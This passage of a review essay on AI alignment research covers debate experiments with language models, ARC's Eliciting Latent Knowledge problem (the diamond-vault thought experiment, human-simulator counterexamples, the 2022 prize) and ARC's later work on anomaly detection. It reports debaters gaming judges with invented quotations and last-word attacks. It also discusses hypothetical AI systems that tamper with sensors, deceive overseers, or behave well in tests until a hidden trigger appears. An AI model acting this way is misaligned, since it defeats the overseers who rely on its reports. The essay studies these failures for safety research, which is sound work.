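- To reflect the stability requirement, they took a majority vote over several checks of the final claim. That makes the verdict on the claim more reliable but doesn't make the argument above it any less fragile.

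They updated the prover only once every five rounds, so it got about 20 updates in a 100-round run. The abstract's claim that the models settled into bad strategies is difficult to reconcile with how little the prover changed. They also describe an ordinary debate as a baseline but report no results for it, so readers can't tell whether these models would have learned to debate under any rules. The experiment is stronger evidence that prover-estimator debate is hard to get started with small models than that its incentives are wrong.

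### The predicted failure and the observed ones

In the two experiments on mathematics, the models had a strong incentive to win and cheated, but not in the way that Barnes and Christiano had described.

| Way of winning | Who benefits | The judge's mistake | Would a better judge help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated argument (predicted) | The debater with the false answer | Accepts a false claim, or rejects true ones to be safe | Not if the judge depends on the debaters to find the flaw |
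| Impersonating the judge (observed without a critic) | The solver | Accepts a wrong solution | Yes |
| Harsh or made-up criticism (observed) | The critic | Rejects a correct solution | Yes |
| Saving an attack for the last word (observed) | The critic | Rejects a correct solution | Probably, and so would changing the order of speeches |

The observed tricks differ from obfuscation in that they exploit the judge's limits rather than the debaters'. In the July experiment, for example, a stronger judge also began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly.

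One of the instructions that Kenton and colleagues tried on Bob comes close to the original problem. It told him that if he couldn't find a mistake, he should not call the solution correct, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it". Barnes and Christiano had warned that a dishonest debater could say exactly this about an honest argument. But Bob raised the same mixture of real objections and quibbles as he did under his other instructions. The judge could usually see through the quibbles, perhaps because it could check most solutions itself.

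These results could mean that obfuscation is rare. Barnes thought this plausible, and another experiment by Kenton and colleagues offers some support. They told Alice to solve each problem, then hide a subtle mistake in her solution and defend the wrong answer. Training led Alice to ignore the instruction and go back to solving the problems correctly, apparently because that was an easier way to win. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. Training seems to favour an honest solution when it is short and the model can find it.

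However, Barnes and Christiano were worried about questions for which no such solution exists. Competition problems are chosen to have fairly short solutions, and a wrong solution usually contains a specific mistake that a good critic can find. Even when Alice was instructed to deceive, she didn't produce an obfuscated argument, because she knew where she had put the mistake. The debates also had at most one critique and one reply, far short of the long exchanges in which human players ran into the problem.

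Training also tends to find the easiest trick first. While capital letters and invented quotations still work, training puts little pressure on a model to learn something as elaborate as obfuscation, which might appear only after developers have fixed the cruder forms of judge hacking. For these reasons, the absence of obfuscation so far is better evidence about the tasks and judges than about how common it would be in debates over hard research questions.

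Some obfuscated arguments may also have gone unnoticed. Even at its best, the Alice trained with debate was wrong on a quarter of new problems. Kenton and colleagues examined samples of the debates but didn't sort the wrong answers that the judge accepted by whether Bob could have located the mistake.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train Bob alone. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but made only slow progress when his reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A debater who can tell that an answer is wrong but can't show it is in the position that Barnes and Christiano described. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from. They could test this by asking the trained Bob to identify the faulty step in each wrong solution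 that he failed to refute. If he can, the judge is the problem. Otherwise, obfuscation becomes a more plausible explanation, though Bob might also just be a poor critic.

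## Eliciting latent knowledge and the human simulator counterexample

Debate relies on an opponent to bring out what a model does not mention. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would instead train the model to report it directly. Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the problem in December 2021, together with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. Their report contains no experiments. They propose a series of training methods and, for each one, look for a situation in which it would fail.

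### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it well, so an AI system does. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these forecasts, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose forecast gets a high rating.

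Many of the plans the system considers are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might trap a thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both forecasts show a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate both plans highly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that the thief in the second plan succeeds with the system's help, not by outwitting it. The system may be able to stop any thief, but its training rewards good ratings, and this plan earns one.

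Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A clever enough plan might defeat them all, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. A person who visits the vault and writes a report is only another sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

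The predictor should already have the missing information. To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, it has to take into account the picture in front of the lens. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Before the system carries out a plan, people can ask, "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answers "no" and the forecast shows a diamond, they can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

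The reporter is hard to train because people can't supply correct answers for plans they don't understand. The obvious method is to train it on cases they do understand. A weak AI operates the vault, taking only actions anyone can follow on video. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but too clumsily to fool anyone. People answer questions about these cases, the reporter is trained to match their answers, and the developers hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening and the most natural way for the reporter to answer questions may be to translate that representation into words.

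### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test such ideas with a game between a builder, who proposes training methods, and a breaker, who looks for failures. One person can play both parts. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works and how the people who label the data think.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that case.
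4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can challenge the story, either by asking for details until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the challenge succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* emphasises that, under the worst-case standard, the builder can't win by pointing out that a test case is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues hope to find a method that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. They would also learn something from a test case that defeated every method anyone could think of and made ELK look impossible.

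A wrong answer from the reporter isn't enough for the breaker to win, because the model might simply be ignorant or confused about the words. The breaker has to show three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- **Its answer is plainly wrong.** If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, "the diamond is still there" is plainly wrong. If someone replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, it's less clear what the right answer is.
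- **The model knows that its answer is wrong.** The usual sign is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while its reporter denies that the event happened.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows" and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. They look for some part of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and, by tracking it, helps the model predict well.

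Readers asked about the restriction to plain cases in the comments under ARC's announcement of the report. Cotra explained that a thief may use technology far beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone. Charlie Steiner objected that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people think about the world. A system under pressure to find loopholes might find the cases where this matters.

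*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets unclear cases aside as long as methods still fail in clear ones. Failure in a clear case is a good reason to reject a method, but accepting one requires a further argument, which the paper sketches in an appendix. It argues that if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so honest answers to plain questions may be enough for safety.

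### The first round

In the first test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people who label the data both model the world with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete set of values for the variables. Inference is the use of these results to calculate how likely each value of a hidden variable is, given what has been observed.

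For example, suppose someone watches the vault carry out a plan they can't follow. They think there is a 10% chance that a thief will take the diamond, and a 1% chance that such a thief would know how to fake the camera image. The chance that the diamond is safe and visible is then 90%, and the chance that it is gone but still appears on camera is 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. If they see the diamond on the video, they should be 0.9/0.901, or about 99.9%, sure that it is safe.

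The predictor's net is much larger and may divide up the world differently. It might have a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point, but no variable for the diamond's location. The predictor infers from the planned actions that there will be a picture in front of the lens and nothing on the pedestal.

The builder hopes for a reporter that translates between the nets, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The reporter searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and picks the value that matches, so it answers that the diamond is gone.

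The breaker describes another reporter, the human simulator. This reporter uses only the footage, the actions and the forecast, and none of the predictor's other inferences. It then does inference in the person's net to predict what a person would conclude from them. In the example, it answers with 99.9% confidence that the diamond is safe.

The table shows how both reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

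| What happens | Camera shows | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly carries the diamond away | Empty pedestal | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | Someone taping up a photo of a diamond | No | No | No | Yes |
| The system fakes the image perfectly | Diamond | No | No | Yes | No |

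The two reporters score equally well on everything except the perfect fake. The training data can't include that case with the right answer, because the people who label the data would be fooled too.

The training data therefore don't decide between the two reporters. The result depends on the learning procedure's inductive bias, meaning which solutions it tends to find when several fit equally well. The usual way to train a neural network is gradient descent, which adjusts the network in many small steps that each reduce its errors. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. The breaker still wins the round, because a method that might produce the human simulator isn't good enough for the worst case. But the obvious plan, much like the Baillie–PSW test for prime numbers, may work even though it has no guarantee.

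### When people make mistakes

The argument so far assumes that the people labelling the data make no mistakes. Suppose a thief in the training data fools them into labelling the diamond as safe. The direct translator is penalised for reporting the theft, while the human simulator repeats the labellers' mistake and is not penalised, so the data favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues leave this problem mostly to an appendix, although they note that Eliezer Yudkowsky had put more weight on it in earlier work. They think developers could make such errors very rare:

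- Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong.
- They could train an AI critic to point out how a person's label might be mistaken.
- They could recheck or throw out the few labels that have an unusually large influence on what the reporter learns.

But collecting a billion labels without a single mistake would require an error rate of about one in a billion. A training method whose inductive bias favoured the direct translator would tolerate a few errors, so Christiano and colleagues consider finding such a method more urgent than perfecting the data.

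*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves exact versions of both points. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels whether programs are correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned either to recognise correct programs or to predict the engineer's verdict. The difference appears only when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

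They describe such situations with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for decisions and rewards. They call a model robustly capable if it chooses the answers with the highest reward however the circumstances change. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable model simulates the evaluator. Random mistakes do less harm because they can't be predicted, so the honest answer may still have the highest expected reward.

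An evaluator might make no mistakes in training but make some in other circumstances. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then still produce the simulator, as long as the training method doesn't favor any of the models that do perfectly on the training data over the others. The result depends mostly on this premise, because a method that could produce any model that fits the data could produce the simulator, which also fits it. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that favors honest models, so "impossibility" in the title is a little strong. The paper contributes definitions precise enough to show which assumption a solution would have to break.

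### Is the test case too simple?

Christiano and colleagues agree that no real predictor is a single tidy Bayes net. They expect a trained model to be a messy mix of shortcuts, correlations, logical deduction and methods nobody has thought of. But under their rules, a test case only has to be possible. A model could plausibly reason about some parts of the world with a Bayes net, so a training method shouldn't fail if one does.

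They also doubt that a more realistic predictor would help the builder. They argue that it would be strange if a method got honest answers from a messy predictor but not from a tidy one whose workings are easy to describe. They tried several other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied. They allow that a method might keep working up to a larger size on a messy model. One that works on Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work on a realistic model with up to a trillion, because most of the realistic model's parameters wouldn't belong to a single picture of the world.

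To show that the story can be made exact, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a version set in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts with objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. To say whether this object is at a certain place, the direct translator looks for the matching pattern of cells, while the human simulator works out the counts and infers what people would believe from them.

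The first round doesn't really need Bayes nets. People label the data by looking at the video and the actions, and a reporter given the same material could learn to imitate that process, whatever form it takes. How the predictor works matters more in the later rounds, where the breaker supposes that the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. A hypothetical case can show that such a difference is possible, but measuring its size requires research on real models.

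The game is also a poor guide to how well a method would work in practice. In the discussion under ARC's announcement, a reader asked how much the report's partial remedies would help if developers combined them. A co-author replied that the game isn't well suited to most questions of this kind, and that without the worst-case standard they would prefer messier reasoning that was closer to experiments.

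### A human operator who knows the trick

If the first plan fails because the labels only reflect what an onlooker would believe, the builder can look for labels from someone who knows more. In the next proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the results.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9 to fake the image. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were used, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond as gone. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so the data now favour the translator.

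The breaker responds with a more thorough simulator, which checks all 100 weaknesses and does the best inference it can using only human concepts. The simulator won't always work out what the operator did. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the faked image will look normal, the predictor must have detected the weakness, and the simulator can detect it too. If the predictor misses the weakness, the direct translator will also answer wrongly. The translator therefore loses its advantage on the training data.

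The two reporters give different answers when the system uses something that no human operator would think of. For example, it might corrupt the camera's memory through a physical effect in transistors that nobody understands, under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the thorough simulator wouldn't. Christiano and colleagues still call the thorough simulator a human simulator, although it simulates someone more careful than any real person.

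### AI assistants that extend human understanding

If the trouble is that people lack the right concepts, AI assistants could help them learn more. These assistants might come from debate or amplification, the methods discussed in earlier sections. Christiano and colleagues know that these methods may not work, but assume for the sake of argument that they do, and that the assistants carry out research and honestly explain the results as well as they can with the available time and resources. The operator can then use this new knowledge to fool observers in ways that the thorough simulator can't work out from the old human concepts.

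This assumption rules out obfuscated arguments, but Christiano and colleagues still find ELK unsolved. After spending some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, Christiano had come to think that the most severe ones remain even if the methods succeed. If he is right, completely fixing debate would still leave models with knowledge that they don't report.

The breaker argues that there is no reason to expect gradient descent and people working with their assistants to learn the same things with the same amount of compute. Gradient descent changes a model in whatever way improves its predictions, while people and their assistants improve their picture of the world through changes they can understand, such as new hypotheses and experiments. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a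 model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more compute to train.

A solution to ELK is supposed to require only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. If those resources run out before people understand everything the predictor has learned, another simulator is still possible. It makes the best inferences it can using the best concepts that people and their assistants could acquire with those resources. As far as anyone can tell, it answers every training question correctly. It fails when the system tampers with the camera using knowledge beyond those concepts.

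This is one of the counterexamples that object to the resources a method needs, so it has less force for someone willing to devote many more resources to safety. It is also rather weakly supported. Christiano and colleagues admit that the builder could win by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. They don't see how to argue for this, or how to refute a breaker who simply answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could discover a fact in a certain way.

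### People who adopt the machine's concepts

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people could use it to improve their own picture of the world. Imitative generalisation is a speculative proposal for doing this. In rough outline, a model learns to predict how people, with AI assistance, would forecast events if they changed their Bayes net in a given way. The developers then search for the change that would produce the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. People adopt that change and use their improved net to operate the vault and label the results.

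The builder hopes this would add to human knowledge without disturbing familiar concepts. People might gain a better understanding of transistors, for example, and still know what a diamond is. The breaker answers that the best net may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People could then use it to predict the video extremely well without knowing how to use it to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

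This is ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model reasons with and the concepts humans use. It can take several forms:

- The model reasons at a lower level, for instance about atoms where people think about solid objects.
- The model reasons at a higher level. It might make long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never mention what any individual wants or believes.
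- The model's reasoning doesn't divide into anything a person would recognise as a concept.

Christiano and colleagues think the example of atoms is useful but unlikely, and worry most about models that people have no language to describe. When they looked inside large language models in 2021, they recognised some structures but much was unfamiliar. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had not yet identified. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue in their proofs by assuming that people and the model share variables.

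ELK may still be possible despite the mismatch. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Discovering the simulation's rules through ordinary science might take humanity tens of thousands of years. But with the code and enough computing power, people could watch the simulation run and look for themselves in it. They might work out in a few years which parts correspond to people and chairs, and the right answer might be obvious once they found it.

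However, the builder has to explain how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model the breaker might describe. Simply searching for a reporter that gives convincing answers could produce another human simulator. After three attempts at better data, the builder still needs another way to make training favour the direct translator, such as penalising some feature of the simulator's structure.

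Christiano was fairly optimistic all the same. In the report, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC has since turned to using a model's internal structure to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, without relying on samples of its behaviour.

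## Counterexamples to later proposals for eliciting latent knowledge

After better data had failed, Christiano and colleagues tried to make training itself prefer the honest reporter, which Friedl and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out. They add a penalty based on the reporter's structure to the quantity that training minimises:

*total loss = errors on the training questions + λ × penalty*

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The direct translator and the human simulator make equally few errors, so training should produce whichever has the lower penalty. The builder therefore needs a feature that always gives the simulator the higher penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried five, and the breaker found an answer to each, though some answers are much weaker than others.

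### Penalties on size and time

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator, especially if developers train a separate reporter for one narrow question. The translator then has to locate only a few concepts, but the simulator still needs its model of people.

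The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Suppose the reporter has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor tracks solid objects, the dictionary can be short. It gets longer if the predictor tracks molecules, longer still if it tracks atoms, and so on. The simulator stays the same size, so it eventually becomes simpler than the dictionary. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex. But they think translation may already be complicated for existing models, whose inner workings are hard to follow.

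A penalty on computation time is harder to get around. A translator may still have to look through many of the predictor's variables, but it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to make its own from the video. The translator's advantage could grow as predictors get larger.

The breaker must therefore also assume that the simulator's inferences are easy on every training question. Inference can be extremely hard. If the video shows an encrypted message, for example, nobody may be able to work out the original. But asking for the original message wouldn't help the builder, because the translator couldn't answer either. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the video, easy to answer from the predictor's internal state, and still possible for people to label correctly. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever dataset of such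 questions. They write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, and they leave the approach open.

### The thief who tampers first

The third penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation, in which the forecast of the video comes last. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which rips some time later. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator needs the rest of the forecast first, because the rip affects what people will believe.

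The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation used to produce the variables it reads. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing all the predictor's computation itself.

The breaker describes a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. He then decides whether to steal the diamond, and will do it only if nobody can find out. Just after the tampering, the predictor can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it can't yet predict whether the diamond will be safe.

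An honest reporter that finds an argument that people will think the diamond is safe has to keep reading to find out whether it is. Another reporter might answer "safe" as soon as it finds either that argument or an argument that the diamond is safe, and so receive a smaller penalty. Training could produce this second reporter if the shortcut ever saves computation on a training question, such as one where people's early belief turns out to be true.

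This failure is less complete than that of the original human simulator. The new reporter often searches for the true answer, so it must contain something like a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues hoped to extract that part by having people with AI assistance learn both the translation and the shortcuts that help the reporter score well, then discard the shortcuts. This would work only if the penalties were strong enough that a typical bad reporter contained a translator, which they considered plausible but less than 50% likely.

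### Memorised predictors and suspicious patterns

The builder can penalise reporters that work with many predictors, to favour a translator over a human simulator. A translator is specific to its predictor: it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would mean nothing in a different predictor. A human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way.

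A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising one predictor. It simulates a human when paired with that predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other. Memorising a large predictor would normally take many parameters, which a complexity penalty would penalise, so the breaker has to suppose that the predictor is enormous but has a short description. A simulation of physics could be like this, since a few laws govern a huge number of atoms. Christiano and colleagues still see "significant promise" in this penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they think is the typical case.

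The fifth proposal compares the reporter's answers across many plans. Suppose that repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory helps the system corrupt the camera image, but people don't know this. Among plans that involve this repeated reading, the system fakes the image 49% of the time and, independently, stops the thief 1% of the time. The diamond then looks safe in about half the forecasts.

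People think tampering and a successful defence each have only a 1% chance. When they see a safe diamond, they find the two explanations equally likely and almost never believe both. Across all these plans, a human simulator will therefore put tampering at about 25%, a successful defence at about 25%, and both together at well under 1%, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. The direct translator reports 49% for tampering and 1% for a successful defence, without this strange pattern, so a penalty on such patterns favours it.

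The breaker answers that a bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. The reporter would have to find where people's picture of the world is wrong, which could take more computation than honest translation. But the breaker can suppose that it takes little computation because there is a useful model between the human's and the predictor's, perhaps twice the size of the human model when the predictor is a trillion times its size. Christiano and colleagues call their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

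The worst-case standard rejects all five penalties alike, but it is still useful to know how much each counterexample has to assume. The counterexample to the complexity penalty assumes only that the predictor is big enough. If that penalty is combined with the others, the breaker has to describe a single world where the predictor is huge but has a short description, human-style inference is easy, and people's beliefs are sometimes settled before the facts. These features may be compatible. In the Game of Life, for example, three rules govern any number of cells. But the longer the list gets, the more likely it is that two features conflict or that no real model has them all. Christiano and colleagues said it was no longer clear whether ELK had any fundamental difficulty or just many technical ones.

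### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that the breaker couldn't defeat without a new counterexample, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising one. It listed the features of the known counterexamples. A winning proposal didn't have to solve ELK, but it had to work in a world with all of these features, or show that some of them couldn't occur together.

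The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the largest prize on offer. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers are useful to a second AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should contain a lot of information about that state. But the reporter could send the information in code, by varying its wording or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. ARC thought such codes would almost always be possible, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that failed in this way.

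Better versions of these proposals allowed only a few possible answers to each question and required the answers to fit together. The reporter then has to hide encoded information in a consistent story. It could use details that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can ban obviously irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering took place. The counterexample still requires the reporter to have an efficient way to encode information in a believable world. ARC called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and gave these proposals prizes.

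Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the world should not cause large changes in its answers. In one example, a thief repeatedly tries to put a screen showing a safe diamond in front of the camera. This takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it happens between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about attempts nine and ten, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe".

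The builder needs a measure of how much the world has changed to penalise that jump, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's internal state. The breaker supposes that the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" then barely changes the state but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter's answers jump too. The builder could ask for a smoother representation, but ARC doubted that one always exists. Even in ordinary physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it ends up.

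Another family of proposals puts a compressor between the predictor and the reporter. The compressor keeps the information the reporter needs to answer a set of questions and discards the information it would need to reconstruct the video. This is meant to stop the reporter from working out what people will see and tailoring its answers to them. But the compressor could simulate the human itself, then pass on only what people would believe. This would compress the information very well, because it discards everything that people have no concepts for.

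The simplest way to do this is to go through every possible world, which no real model could manage. ARC wasn't sure that the counterexample was computationally feasible and agreed that compression makes a bad reporter's job harder. The breaker has to assume that some shortcut exists that takes little computation. ARC expected a real compressor to translate honestly in some places and simulate people in others.

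The awards for other proposals show the same distinction:

| Proposal | How training could still produce a bad reporter | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary when the video doesn't | The reporter uses the predictor's state to pick a believable story at random | Honourable mention |
| Reject reporters that help another model predict people | The reporter contains a scrambled human simulator that no other model can use | Honourable mention |
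| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | People's beliefs sometimes take less reading to work out than the truth | Prize, usually because the proposal had other ingredients |
| Change one of the reporter's answers, rerun the predictor and check the rest | The reporter learns to recognise the change and acts out the hypothetical case | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adopts a second way of reasoning, and simulating people is the easier way to cover it | Prize |

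Barnes, who had helped discover the obfuscated arguments problem, and Nate Thomas were among the winners for the last idea.

These grades are rough. ARC acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. A proposal could also miss a prize just because someone had already described the counterexample that defeats it. The admitted need for extra assumptions is better evidence of a proposal's strength than the size of its prize.

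### From penalties to explanations

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or have a clear sense of why ELK is hard. It is debatable whether they did. The contest produced useful ideas, but no method without a counterexample and no test case that defeats every method, and ARC changed its approach.

The new approach grew out of the idea favoured most in the 2021 report, which was to ask *why* a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. A direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect how the predictor works, while a human simulator's are consistent because they are selected to form a story that people will find consistent. An algorithm that could find these reasons could tell the two reporters apart even when their answers match.

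The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the vault. Developers collect many cases where the diamond actually stays put and find an explanation for why the camera keeps showing it. If a new plan leads to the same picture for a different reason, the method flags the plan. Nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, so this could avoid the problem of ontology mismatch.

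The approach requires an exact definition of an explanation. Mathematical proof is too strict, since nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network. ARC therefore turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate an answer by assuming that things are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If whether a number is prime had no bearing on whether the number two above it is prime, about one number in 191 would start a pair of primes two apart. The same calculation for larger numbers predicts that such pairs never run out. Mathematicians find this argument convincing, although it is not a proof.

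In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed ARC's attempt to formalise such reasoning. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes the rest of the plan, in which ARC would have to define heuristic arguments, find sufficiently specific arguments for important behaviours, and check whether a particular output happened for the reason given. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. Finding the arguments was the main risk, because there was no simple reason to think it could be done efficiently.

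### Obstacles from inside ARC

David Matolcsi worked on this plan from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. His three 2025 posts are the fullest public account of its problems, although he warns that he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's views.

Matolcsi's biggest worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is about facts that a model picked up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what people write, and nothing inside the model explains it further. But if an explanation may treat any regularity as a brute fact, it could do the same with "the model behaves well when asked", and would then reveal nothing about deception.

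A search for explanations can also fail by explaining too much. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might use up the available compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to safety. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists this problem, which ARC calls capacity allocation, as open, along with brute facts and the risk of cherry-picked explanations.

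Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) discusses false alarms. Suppose a thief attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI honestly defends the diamond with its own swarm. If the original examples had no nanobots, the camera now shows a diamond for an unusual reason, even though nothing is wrong.

ARC's proposed repair relies on half-finished tampering making the cameras disagree. Removing half of the AI's actions from an honest plan to protect the diamond might let the thief succeed, but all the cameras will agree. Removing half from a plan to fake the images may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. The predictor could check for such disagreements before anyone carried out the plan.

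But suppose the thief is the one trying to fake the images, and the AI defends every camera. Removing half of the AI's actions leaves half the cameras unprotected, so the cameras show conflicting images and an honest AI fails the test. Matolcsi reports that ARC accepted this counterexample and had no answer to it. The change of approach had thus led back to the builder-breaker game, though this counterexample involves rejecting an honest system, whereas the earlier ones involved accepting a dishonest reporter.

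ARC also wanted to use explanations to estimate the chance of very rare disasters. If 10,000 test runs go well, the true failure rate could still be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and more tests may be too expensive. An estimate based on the model's internal structure might distinguish these cases. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that ARC's methods beat ordinary random sampling in early experiments. But Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) points out that they did worse than importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for this bias.

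A counterexample from Christiano also threatens this plan. A model could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Those factors have an astronomically small chance of appearing in any list of test inputs that developers can generate today, so the estimated risk will be tiny and training to reduce it will have almost no effect.

ARC's usual reply to such difficulties was that an explanation only has to contain as much information as the model does. Matolcsi was never sure what this meant. He argues that if it means extracting the probability a deceptive model internally assigns to having a chance to strike, the plan requires a solution to ELK, the problem it was supposed to solve.

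### ARC's position in 2026

By December 2025 ARC had reorganised its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle, according to a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). The principle is the conjecture that, for any type of neural network, some method can estimate the average behaviour of randomly chosen networks from their structure at least as well as sampling can. The visitor had found ELK philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models, whereas the new principle produces concrete problems.

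An estimate of this kind must never assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose someone wants to estimate what share of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 do. Extrapolating from this sample gives 52%. A structural estimate still assumes an even split among the unchecked numbers, so it rises only from 50% to about 50.000002%. This matters for safety because a deceptive model may behave differently in tests than it does elsewhere.

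ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to find a better one. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that a general method doesn't account for. Somebody has to find that structure and supply it to the method, and an ARC researcher acknowledged in a 2026 overview that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. Obfuscation is also a danger, as it was for the earlier contest proposals that looked for a human simulator inside the reporter. A trained network's workings might be so obscure that no feasible analysis could recover them, so ARC plans to track the structure as it forms during training.

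The same overview describes mechanistic anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody had turned it into an exact conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it.

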